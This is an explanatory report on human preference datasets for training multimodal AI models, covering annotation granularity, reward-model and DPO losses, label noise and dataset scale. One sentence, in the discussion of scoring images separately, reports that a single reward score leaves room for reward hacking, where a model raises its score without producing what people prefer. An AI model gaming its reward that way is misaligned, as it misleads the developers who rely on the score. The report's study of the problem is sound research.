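# Human preference datasets for multimodal models: annotation granularity, coverage and label quality

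## What a preference dataset contains and how a model learns from it

Each entry in a human preference dataset contains a request to an AI model, two or more outputs, and a record of which output people judged better. Developers collect these comparisons because many of the tasks they want a model to do, such as describing a photograph or generating a picture of a country road, have no single correct answer, but most people who see two attempts side by side can tell which they prefer.

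The comparisons are used late in training. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), divides the training of a multimodal model (one that takes in or produces more than text, here mainly images and video) into phases. In pre-training, the model learns to relate images to language, mostly from captioned pictures. In instruction tuning, it learns from example dialogues to answer questions in the expected form. Alignment with human preference comes last and usually uses pairs of better and worse outputs.

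### Two kinds of model, two kinds of record

An understanding model gives text answers about an image or video. Its best-known fault is hallucination, a statement that the image or video does not support. Yu and colleagues describe reducing hallucination as the original purpose of aligning these models. A generation model produces an image or video from a written prompt.

The table below shows one record for understanding and one for generation. The understanding record is invented. The generation record pairs two invented images with a real prompt from Arena, a public website where people compare the outputs of AI models without knowing which model produced each one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt as an example of a strict request.

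| | Understanding model | Generation model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Describe this picture." | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" |
| Input image | Photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence | None |
| Output A | "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence." | A plain pixel-art ship from above, on white |
| Output B | "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence while a farmer fills their trough." | A richly shaded ship in front of a field of stars |
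| Label | A is better | A is better |

In the horse record, the photograph is part of the question and both answers share it, so a judge has to check the text of each answer against the picture. In the spaceship record, the images are the outputs, and a judge has to weigh how they look against how well they match the prompt. Another person might well choose the ship with the stars because it is prettier. Neither person's label would show whether the choice was based on appearance or on the match to the prompt.

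Researchers usually call the better output "chosen" and the other "rejected". The two outputs and their prompt form a preference pair, and most datasets report their size as a number of pairs.

### Who compares, and what they compare

Some developers hire crowd workers to compare answers. For LLaVA-RLHF, an early dataset for image-understanding models, workers saw two answers and had to choose the one that matched the image better and contained fewer hallucinations. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset contains 10,000 preferences.

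Other projects train and supervise their annotators. MM-RLHF, also for understanding models, took more than 50 annotators two months, with eight experts checking the work. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. For HPDv3, a dataset for generation models, candidates had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 image pairs before they could start. Between 9 and 19 people then compared each pair in the dataset, according to *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

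Preference data can also come from users of a public service, who write their own prompts and judge the results for their own purposes. For Pick-a-Pic, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it, users of a web interface entered a prompt, compared the images and marked a preference or a tie. The largest collection of this kind in this report is Arena's. Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million of its votes from April 2025 to June 2026, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. These users have no training or guidelines, but they know what they wanted when they typed the prompt, which a hired annotator has to guess. Ma and colleagues used both sources, combining their hired annotators' judgements with the choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, had made among their own pictures.

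AI models can also judge responses. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) says that AI feedback followed the early human datasets because of the cost of annotation. VLFeedback, for instance, has about 80,000 examples graded by OpenAI's GPT-4V. *Learning What Matters* (2026) pooled seven datasets for multimodal understanding models, recorded which had AI labels and which had labels that people gave or checked, and treated the latter as more faithful.

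The outputs being compared come from different sources. For LLaVA-RLHF, both answers came from LLaVA, the model the project aimed to improve. For images, Zhang and colleagues drew MM-RLHF's answers from four strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena's votes cover more than 100 image generators, and HPDv3 also compares generated images with real photographs. Someone can also create one output of a pair by editing the other, either correcting a faulty answer to get the chosen output or damaging a good one to get the rejected output.

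The source of the compared outputs matters for training, because a label gives information only about those outputs. Amirloo and colleagues point out that most preference data comes from models other than the one being trained, and that even data from the model itself goes out of date as training changes the model. The model may then make mistakes that do not appear in any pair in the dataset.

### Turning comparisons into scores

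Developers train a reward model on preference labels to score outputs as people would. They usually start with a pretrained model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. Ban and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Their reward model reads the prompt and one image and returns a score, then does the same for the other image in the pair.

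No annotator ever wrote down such a score. To learn one from choices alone, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. It states that the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With r_w for the score of the chosen output ("winner") and r_l for that of the rejected one ("loser"), this means minimising, on average over all pairs,

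loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the chosen image scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1. The model then predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the chosen image, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the predicted chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives a loss of only 0.05, so further training on a pair that the model already separates clearly gains little.

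The slope of this curve determines how strongly each pair affects the model. Its size equals one minus the predicted probability of the label, so it is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.73 at a gap of −1, and 0.95 at a gap of −3. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it gets most wrong, which is useful unless the annotator chose the wrong image by mistake.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for the same prompt changes nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts.

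Bradley-Terry also places all options on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each comparison. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states the underlying assumption for images, that a preference depends on the quality of each image by itself and not on any interaction between the two.

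The assumption lets a reward model score one image without a rival to compare it with, but it may reduce accuracy. In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their reward model to score each image separately and another to look at both images and predict the preference directly. The version that saw both did better throughout their tests. But it cannot score a single image, which is how developers commonly use image reward models trained on pairs, according to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026). The same paper objects that reducing several dimensions of preference to one score leaves room for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without producing what people prefer.

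### Using the labels to change a model

Developers can use a reward model to improve the model that produces the outputs, called the policy. The policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning reinforces those that score well. Amirloo and colleagues write the goal of this training as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before alignment. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

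*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut for language models, DPO, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces, starts from a known solution. For any reward r, the policy that best meets the goal above gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the two probabilities:

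r = β · log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Put this into Bradley-Terry, which looks only at differences, and the unknown last term cancels. Write g_w for the logarithm of that probability ratio for the chosen output and g_l for the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

loss = −log σ(β · (g_w − g_l))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. For an understanding model, these are the probabilities of the answer given the question and the image. For a generation model, they are harder to obtain, because the common diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, do not directly compute the probability of a finished image. Ban and colleagues mention Diffusion-DPO as the method that adapts the loss to these models.

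At the start the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1, and every pair costs 0.69. Now let training double the probability of the chosen answer and halve that of the rejected one. The difference g_w − g_l becomes 1.39. With β at 0.1, the starting value that Zhang and colleagues used, the predicted preference is only 53% and the loss 0.63, so the pair keeps pulling. With β at 0.5 the same change already gives 67% and a loss of 0.41. To predict a 73% preference the policy has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.5. A small β thus lets the data draw the policy far from its starting point, and a large one keeps it close. (The factor of 22,000 is less drastic than it sounds. The probability of an answer of 100 tokens, the word pieces in which a model writes, is a product of 100 factors, and raising each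 by about 10% is enough.)

DPO has one fewer training stage, but it learns only from the outputs in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new ones. Both methods use the label through the same function, and the plain loss does not distinguish careful judgements from careless ones.

### Preference accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its preference accuracy. They set aside some labelled pairs before training, then use the trained model to score both outputs in each pair. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen output scores higher, and random guessing would give 50%.

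Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A chosen output that scores 0.01 higher than the rejected one counts as much as one that scores 5 higher, although their losses are 0.69 and 0.007. Accuracy also depends on the test pairs, because almost any model scores high on a set full of obvious differences. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a stricter variant, ACC+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model orders all of its pairs correctly. Four strictly ranked answers make six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly has an accuracy of 83% on that prompt and an ACC+ of zero.

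The test has only 170 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a lead of two or three points means little.

### What a label can hold

Both example records have the simplest possible label. More detailed labels, which researchers describe as having finer annotation granularity, can also show how much better an output is, in which dimension, in which passage or region, and why.

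The way annotators are asked for a preference affects what the dataset records. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two text-only datasets with this in mind. In one, annotators picked the best of four answers, which yields three pairs but doesn't rank the other three answers. In the other, they rated each answer from 1 to 100, which orders every pair except ties and also gives a margin. Annotators for MultiPref, another text-only dataset, marked whether each preference was clear or slight, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the dataset to study preference strength. The following table covers types of annotation, from a simple choice to written reasons.

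| Kind of label | Example | Reported size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice between two outputs, or a tie | Pick-a-Pic | Over 500,000 examples | *Towards General Preference Alignment* |
| Best of several outputs | HPDv1 | About 25,000 choices, 99,000 images | Ma and colleagues |
| Choice with its strength, clear or slight | MultiPref (text only) | 10,461 pairs | *ResponseRank* |
| Correction of the faulty passages | RLHF-V | 5,700 examples in its updated version | Amirloo and colleagues |
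| Separate choices for separate criteria | DyCoDataset-20K | 23,378 image pairs, 94,572 criteria | Qian and colleagues |
| Ranking and scores with written reasons | MM-RLHF | 29,997 prompts, over 120,000 pairs | Zhang and colleagues |

The dataset sizes count different things (choices, corrected answers, criteria), so they are not directly comparable. Finer labels tend to cost more. Qian and colleagues, whose annotators settled on about four criteria per image pair, call this substantially more expensive than asking for an overall preference. Whether the extra detail is worth the money also depends on the training method, because the plain Bradley-Terry loss does not use margins or reasons.

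Datasets with the same kind of label and the same number of pairs can still produce different reward models. Li and colleagues built preference pairs from web captions, with the original caption as the chosen output and a slightly falsified copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue, as the rejected output. They split the pairs into two halves according to whether CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits an image, could detect the change, and trained a reward model on each half. The two models performed equally well on a general benchmark of preference accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The experiment used no human labels, so disagreement among annotators cannot explain the gap. The models differed only in which comparisons they were trained on.

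## What the number of pairs measures

A dataset's reported size may count prompts, outputs, pairs or individual judgements, and these numbers can differ several-fold for the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues report more than 120,000 pairs for MM-RLHF from only 29,997 questions, because an annotator who ranks K outputs makes K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs, and ranking three gives three.

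MM-RLHF has four answers to each of its 25,762 image and safety questions and three answers to each of its 4,235 video questions. If annotators had ranked every set of answers without ties, the dataset would have 167,277 pairs. It has fewer, presumably because annotators could judge answers to be equally good.

Ranking four answers produces six pairs, but these carry less information than six pairs from different questions. Four answers have only 24 possible orders, whereas six independent labels have 64 possible combinations. If an annotator misreads the photograph and ranks the best answer last, that one mistake makes three of the six labels wrong. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering by dividing the count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With four pairs per question and an assumed ρ of 0.5, MM-RLHF's 120,000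 pairs would carry about as much information as 48,000 independent pairs.

Other projects have very different proportions. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces HPDv3++, the successor to HPDv3, which has 95,000 pairs labelled for how well the image follows the prompt and 117,000 labelled for how good it looks. For a simulation with text, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used each answer in only one pair, giving 300 pairs per prompt.

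| Dataset | Prompts | Outputs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 29,997 | About 116,000 model answers | Over 120,000 |
| HPDv3++ | 185,000 | Over 1.1 million images | 212,000 |
| Simulation by Aouad and colleagues (text only) | 1,000 | 600,000 answers | 300,000 |

The simulation has the most pairs and by far the fewest prompts. HPDv3++ has the most images, but its 212,000 pairs can include at most 424,000 of them, so more than half of its images are not in any labelled pair. None of these columns gives the number of judgements. The original HPDv3 has 9 to 19 judges per pair, so it contains at least nine times as many judgements as pairs.

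### What random mistakes cost

Suppose that careful people would choose output A over output B with probability p, and that accidents such as a misclick reverse a fraction e of the labels. A label in favour of A then arises in two ways: the person prefers A and the label survives, or the person prefers B and the label flips. The chance of a recorded win for A is

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

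If one output is preferred with probability p, the signal in the labels is the distance of p from ½, where neither output leads. Flipping a fraction e of the labels at random multiplies that distance by (1 − 2e) and changes p to p′. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on aligning language models, proves that a policy that fits the noisy labels perfectly under the DPO loss learns p′ instead of p. With 25% of labels flipped, a 73% preference appears as 61.5%, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two outputs' scores falls from 1 to 0.47.

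As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the better output is still expected to get most of the labels, so enough labels will identify it. The share of n labels that favour A varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n when the comparison is close. If flips halve the expected share's distance from ½, the standard error must also halve, which takes four times as many labels. In general, close comparisons need 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as they would without flips.

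If the true preference is 55 to 45, it takes about 400 clean labels to put the lead two standard errors away from a tie. With 25% of the labels flipped, it takes about 1,600. By this measure, one million pairs with 25% of their labels flipped are equivalent to about 250,000 clean pairs. At 10% flipped they are equivalent to 640,000, and at 40% to 40,000.

A clear-cut preference of 90 to 10 needs only two or three clean labels by this rough standard, but about 21 when 25% of labels are flipped. The increase is more than fourfold, but the total is still small. Most of the extra labels required by noise are therefore for pairs of similar quality.

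Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the same rate for training as a whole. Their bound on the error of the trained policy is of the order of

1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep the bound constant as flips increase, n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2e)². The result applies to a corrected version of the DPO loss:

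corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(recorded label) − e · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels, so the trained preferences no longer shrink toward ½. The correction does not recover the lost information, so the bound still contains the extra factor. It also needs a value for e, which the researchers suggest choosing by cross-validation, and assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, and the experiments used only text.

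### Errors that more labels do not remove

All of this assumes that mistakes are random. In the earlier example, one description of the horse was accurate and the other, longer one included an invented farmer. Perhaps 60% of careful readers would choose the accurate description, while 60% of hurried readers would choose the longer one because it sounds more informative. With 100 hurried labels, the wrong answer leads by two standard errors. With 10,000, it leads by 20. The random error has shrunk to a tenth, but the 20-point difference between hurried and careful readers has not changed, and the reward model will now learn to prefer the wrong answer more reliably.

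AI labels can have the same problem, since one model can repeat its biases across a whole dataset. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) studied image inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture, and took its preference labels from existing reward models. More samples and more candidate images per sample generally improved the results. Where performance declined, the paper gives biases shared by the reward models as the suspected cause. The evaluation relied partly on the same reward models that supplied the labels, so some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with those models rather than with people.

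### More pairs or more votes per pair

A developer with money for 30,000 judgements could have one person judge each of 30,000 pairs, or three people judge each of 10,000. Suppose that every rater is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Label accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, but each label now requires three judgements. In the table, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² as much as a clean one.

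| | One vote per pair | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct labels | 75% | 84% |
| Worth of one label | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Worth per judgement | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Equivalent number of clean labels | 7,500 | About 4,700 |

For training, single votes are better than majority labels from three raters. With five raters per pair, the majority is right 90% of the time, but the worth per judgement falls further, to 0.13. Part of the loss occurs because majority voting gives a 2–1 split and a unanimous choice the same label. Training on all three votes separately would keep that information, but the dataset would still cover only a third as many pairs.

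The calculation includes only the cost of judgements. If producing a pair of outputs costs c times as much as judging it once, a single label yields 0.25/(1 + c) per unit of money and a three-person majority yields 0.47/(3 + c). The majority is better value when c exceeds about 1.25. For a pair of images from a cheap generator, c will usually be lower than that, but it may well be higher for long videos or answers written by specialists.

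Repeated labels are also worthwhile in test sets, because every wrong label distorts the measurement. If 25% of the test labels are flipped at random, a reward model that is right 90% of the time appears to score 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to score 65%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5. Finally, measuring how much people disagree requires showing some pairs to more than one person, because researchers can't tell a mistake from a minority preference with a single vote.

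Repetition is expensive when the material takes long to read. At over eight minutes each, MM-RLHF's 9,575 image questions with long answers took its annotators more than 1,270 hours. Three independent readings would have taken more than 3,800. (Spread over the six pairs of a strict ranking, eight minutes is only about 80 seconds per pair, which helps explain why projects rank several answers instead of collecting separate pairs.)

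### Early evidence from text datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public text-only datasets by scale, tolerance of label noise and the difference between the answers in each pair. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on subsets of different sizes, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

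More data helped on held-out pairs. The gains were largest for SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, at 2.4% to 4.7% for each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an older dataset of helpful and harmless answers. SafeRLHF led on safety at every sample size, while HH-RLHF led on reasoning.

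For the noise test, they reversed a random share of the training labels. Accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, while the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. The formula implies this, because flipping fewer than half the labels weakens a preference without reversing it, and accuracy depends only on which output scores higher. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower end of that range can be close to chance. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean 55% accuracy, while random guessing would give 50%, or 71% of the best.

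Flipped labels look more harmful when researchers test the policy instead of a reward model. *CompassDPO* (2026), also limited to text, reversed up to 30% of the labels in a SafeRLHF training set and aligned models directly on it. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to the reversed labels, and every version of DPO tested, including those designed for noisy labels, got worse as more labels were reversed.

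Shen and colleagues also tested whether models learn more from pairs of dissimilar answers than from random pairs. The advantage appeared mainly in the smallest model. For models with a billion parameters or more, a training set of dissimilar pairs was about as good as a random one of the same size.

### When larger text datasets help

Later studies used far more data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million text pairs, mostly from public datasets, and curated them in stages. People labelled a small part under strict rules. Language models then labelled more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Trained reward models checked the rest for consistency. In an experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small initial set, while adding more curated pairs kept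 raising the score.

Random label flips alone can hardly explain why the uncurated pairs failed. Even with 40% of labels reversed, 12 million pairs should provide as much information as 480,000 clean ones, if the pairs are independent. It seems more likely that the uncurated pairs shared systematic errors or repeated what the model had already learned.

In the same project, Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of pairs that curation had rejected and added these pairs to the 26 million curated ones. Their best model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This fits the formula too, since 1 − 2e is negative when more than half of the labels in a group are wrong. Reversing all the labels in such a group recovers the signal, but finding one is difficult.

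They also measured how much additional annotation effort improves a reward model's score. The starting model scored 71.0, and pairs labelled by people who saw only the conversation and two answers added 0.4 points. Giving the annotators a description of the task and guidelines for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, which required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code for programming questions, raised it to 3.2. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points even without any such care, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but the largest is well outside that range.

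Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, make a stronger case for sheer size. They turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million pairs, with the answer that had more net votes as the chosen one, and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. What more data achieved depended on the test:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies to the wrong question, the loss kept falling for all model sizes.
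- On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve on any.
- On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose, at every model size.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests reflect tastes, such as a preference for long answers, that conflict with those of StackExchange voters. Many judgements about generated images are also matters of taste, but WorldPM contains no images, so it is uncertain whether performance on such judgements would level off in the same way.

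In the same study, the later millions of pairs mainly improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which voters had preferred the shorter answer. Voters usually preferred the longer answer, and very early in training the model already ordered 82% of the pairs in which it won correctly, compared with 57% of the pairs in which the shorter answer won. As the amount of data grew, accuracy on the first group stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

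Large amounts of general preference data also helped most when specialised data was scarce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on three specialised datasets, with and without first training them on the 15 million forum pairs. On a test of judging code, training on the forum pairs first raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 8.6 points with 7,000 specialised pairs, 2.9 with 100,000 and 1.3 with 800,000.

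The source of the pairs still mattered when their number was held equal. In a preliminary comparison using 800,000 pairs from each site, accuracy on the broad benchmark RMB was 76.7% with pairs from StackExchange, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%.

Aouad and colleagues simulated how quickly the returns diminish. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 new answers, and scored the picks with the large model. The gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They explain that training on preferences resembles choosing the best of many random draws, where the best of 1,000 is only slightly better than the best of 100.

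On that curve, two thirds of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by 30,000. Doubling to 600,000 would add another 9% of that improvement. The curve had the same shape when the researchers sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. Such errors fall mostly on close pairs and are milder than flips that are equally likely for every pair. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so it is less certain that the curve follows a square root than that it flattens. The study increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so it doesn't show what effect more comparisons on the same prompts would have had.

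### Evidence from multimodal datasets

Studies with images are smaller and rely heavily on AI labels. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 470,000 pairs for understanding models and reached 79.4% overall accuracy on three benchmarks. Adding uncurated public datasets brought the total to 942,000 pairs and lowered accuracy to 75.5%. Correcting or removing doubtful labels left 929,000 pairs and raised accuracy to 80.5%.

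The drop appears only in overall accuracy, which counts every test item equally, and one benchmark supplies 77% of the items. If each benchmark counts equally, the three results are 81.0%, 81.7% and 84.1%, and the uncurated data helped slightly. Curation comes out ahead on both measures.

In *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a much smaller selection can nearly match a full dataset. They had a reward model judge 17,000 difficult pairs and kept the 2,500 it judged with the least uncertainty. Training on these gave 71.1% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers about images, compared with 71.4% for all 17,000. Ordering the selected pairs from easy to hard raised the result to 77.2%.

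The selection itself accounts for little of that. A random 2,500 pairs gave 69.8%, and a difference of one or two points on a test of 1,247 items may be chance. Although the totals were nearly equal, the selected pairs without the sorting raised accuracy on reasoning from 68.8% to 84.5% but lowered it on hallucinations from 76.5% to 68.5%. All of these models had already learned from 100,000 examples of reasoned judgements, so the results are evidence about what to add to a trained reward model, and only weak evidence about how many pairs one needs at the start.

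Larger datasets help in some multimodal experiments. *VaPR* (2025) aligned understanding models with 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 pairs, and all of them improved as the number rose. LLaVA, the weaker starting model, gained a lot from the first 3,000 and progressively less after that. The stronger Qwen models gained modestly at first and benefited more from the larger sets. The number of pairs needed can therefore differ between models.

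Text-only preference pairs can also improve a multimodal reward model. *BaseReward* (2025) trained a separate multimodal reward model on each of several datasets. Models trained on some text-only datasets did as well on multimodal benchmarks as the model trained on MMPR, a dataset with images, and clearly better on one benchmark. The paper attributes the improvement to the amount of safety and mathematics material in the text data. Two other datasets, one of them a text collection from Reddit, added little, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety or poor quality.

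## Rankings, ties and how strongly one output is preferred

A developer can ask annotators to record more about each comparison instead of collecting more pairs. The simplest additions are a ranking of several outputs, the option to call a tie, and a grade for how much better the preferred output is. These all concern whole outputs, so annotators don't have to locate faults or explain their choices.

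### What a plain choice leaves out

Plain choices carry some information about strength, because Bradley-Terry converts frequencies into score gaps. If 95% of people choose output A, the fitted gap is 2.9, and if 55% do, it is 0.2. But the frequency measures how consistently people prefer an output, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose two descriptions of the horse photograph are identical except that one misspells "fence". Almost everyone would choose the correct spelling, so the gap would be large, although few people would care much. A description with an invented farmer is a far worse answer, but if hurried readers rejected it only 60% of the time, the gap would be 0.4. Asking annotators to grade the strength of their preference can distinguish these two cases.

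A ranking gives the order of the outputs but not how much better one is than another. If three descriptions of an image are accurate and nearly equal, and a fourth mentions a farmer who isn't there, only the difference between third and fourth place matters. Yet those two descriptions are one place apart in the ranking, while the first and third are two places apart.

Developers can train on a ranking by splitting it into pairs or by treating it as a single observation. The standard formula for a whole ranking, the Plackett-Luce model, assumes that the annotator first picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the order A, B, C, D it gives

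P = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))

The Plackett-Luce loss for a ranking reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss when there are only two outputs. For a ranking of four outputs with equal scores, the Plackett-Luce loss is 3.18. Summing the Bradley-Terry loss over the six pairs gives 4.16, because it counts one ranking as six independent labels.

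Zhang and colleagues split MM-RLHF's rankings into pairs, using every pair of answers with different ranks. They note that many recent methods for multimodal models concentrate on the hardest pairs. Using every pair keeps more of the ranking, but a plain loss then treats a pair ranked third and fourth the same as a pair ranked first and fourth.

### Strength as a margin or a weight

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared several ways of training on graded preferences, using text only. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They first rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then marked one of the two as slightly better, better or much better. With these grades coded as m = 1, 2 or 3, the losses are

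plain loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

margin loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

weighted loss = −m · log σ(r_w − r_l)

Meta's researchers introduced the margin loss for the language model Llama 2. It subtracts the grade from the score gap, so a much better answer must score 3 points higher than the other before its loss falls to 0.69, the plain loss at a tie. Wang and colleagues proposed the weighted loss, which has the same effect as including a pair once, twice or three times in the training data, depending on its grade. The table shows each loss for a given score gap and grade.

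| Score gap | Annotators' grade | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model has the order right but the margin loss is still above 2. Wang and colleagues worry that such high losses could push a model away from correct predictions. The weighted loss is highest when the model gets a strong preference badly wrong. They also expect the weighted loss to be more robust to annotation errors, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the least weight.

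The weighted loss also changes what the scores mean when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The plain loss is lowest when A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, and the margin loss gives almost the same result. The weighted loss counts A's votes as 0.6 × 1 and B's as 0.4 × 3, so the best-fitting probability for A is 0.6/1.8, or 33%. The reward model therefore learns to prefer B, even though most annotators preferred A. That may be the right outcome if A has a serious fault that most annotators overlooked, but the weighting also gives more influence to annotators who use strong grades freely.

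For the comparison, Wang and colleagues trained all the reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. Some models learned only from preferences, while others first learned to predict the helpfulness ratings. They also used the same three formulas in DPO and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, with another AI model judging the answers.

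| Loss | Reward model, preferences only | Reward model, ratings first | Policy trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The weighted loss produced the best reward model in both settings, but its lead is not much larger than the test's margin of error. RewardBench has 2,985 items, which implies a margin of about one point for each score, and the researchers also used RewardBench results to choose which version of each model to report. The strength grades made no clear difference in DPO. On Arena Hard, all three policies scored slightly below the model's 55.7 before training, with margins of error of nearly 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses an AI judge, the three policies scored within one point of each other.

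### Preferences against ratings

The same annotators had rated and compared the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could also test whether training on ratings works better than training on preferences. The usual loss for a rating is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, about the same as the 92.7 from graded preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels.

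However, ratings were a poor source of preference pairs. A policy trained with DPO on preferences derived from the difference between two helpfulness ratings scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.4 for a policy trained on direct preferences and 38.1 for the model before training. The standard errors were about 1.5 points, so the difference between the two policies is unlikely to be chance. On a five-point scale, two answers often get the same rating even when people can tell which is better. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

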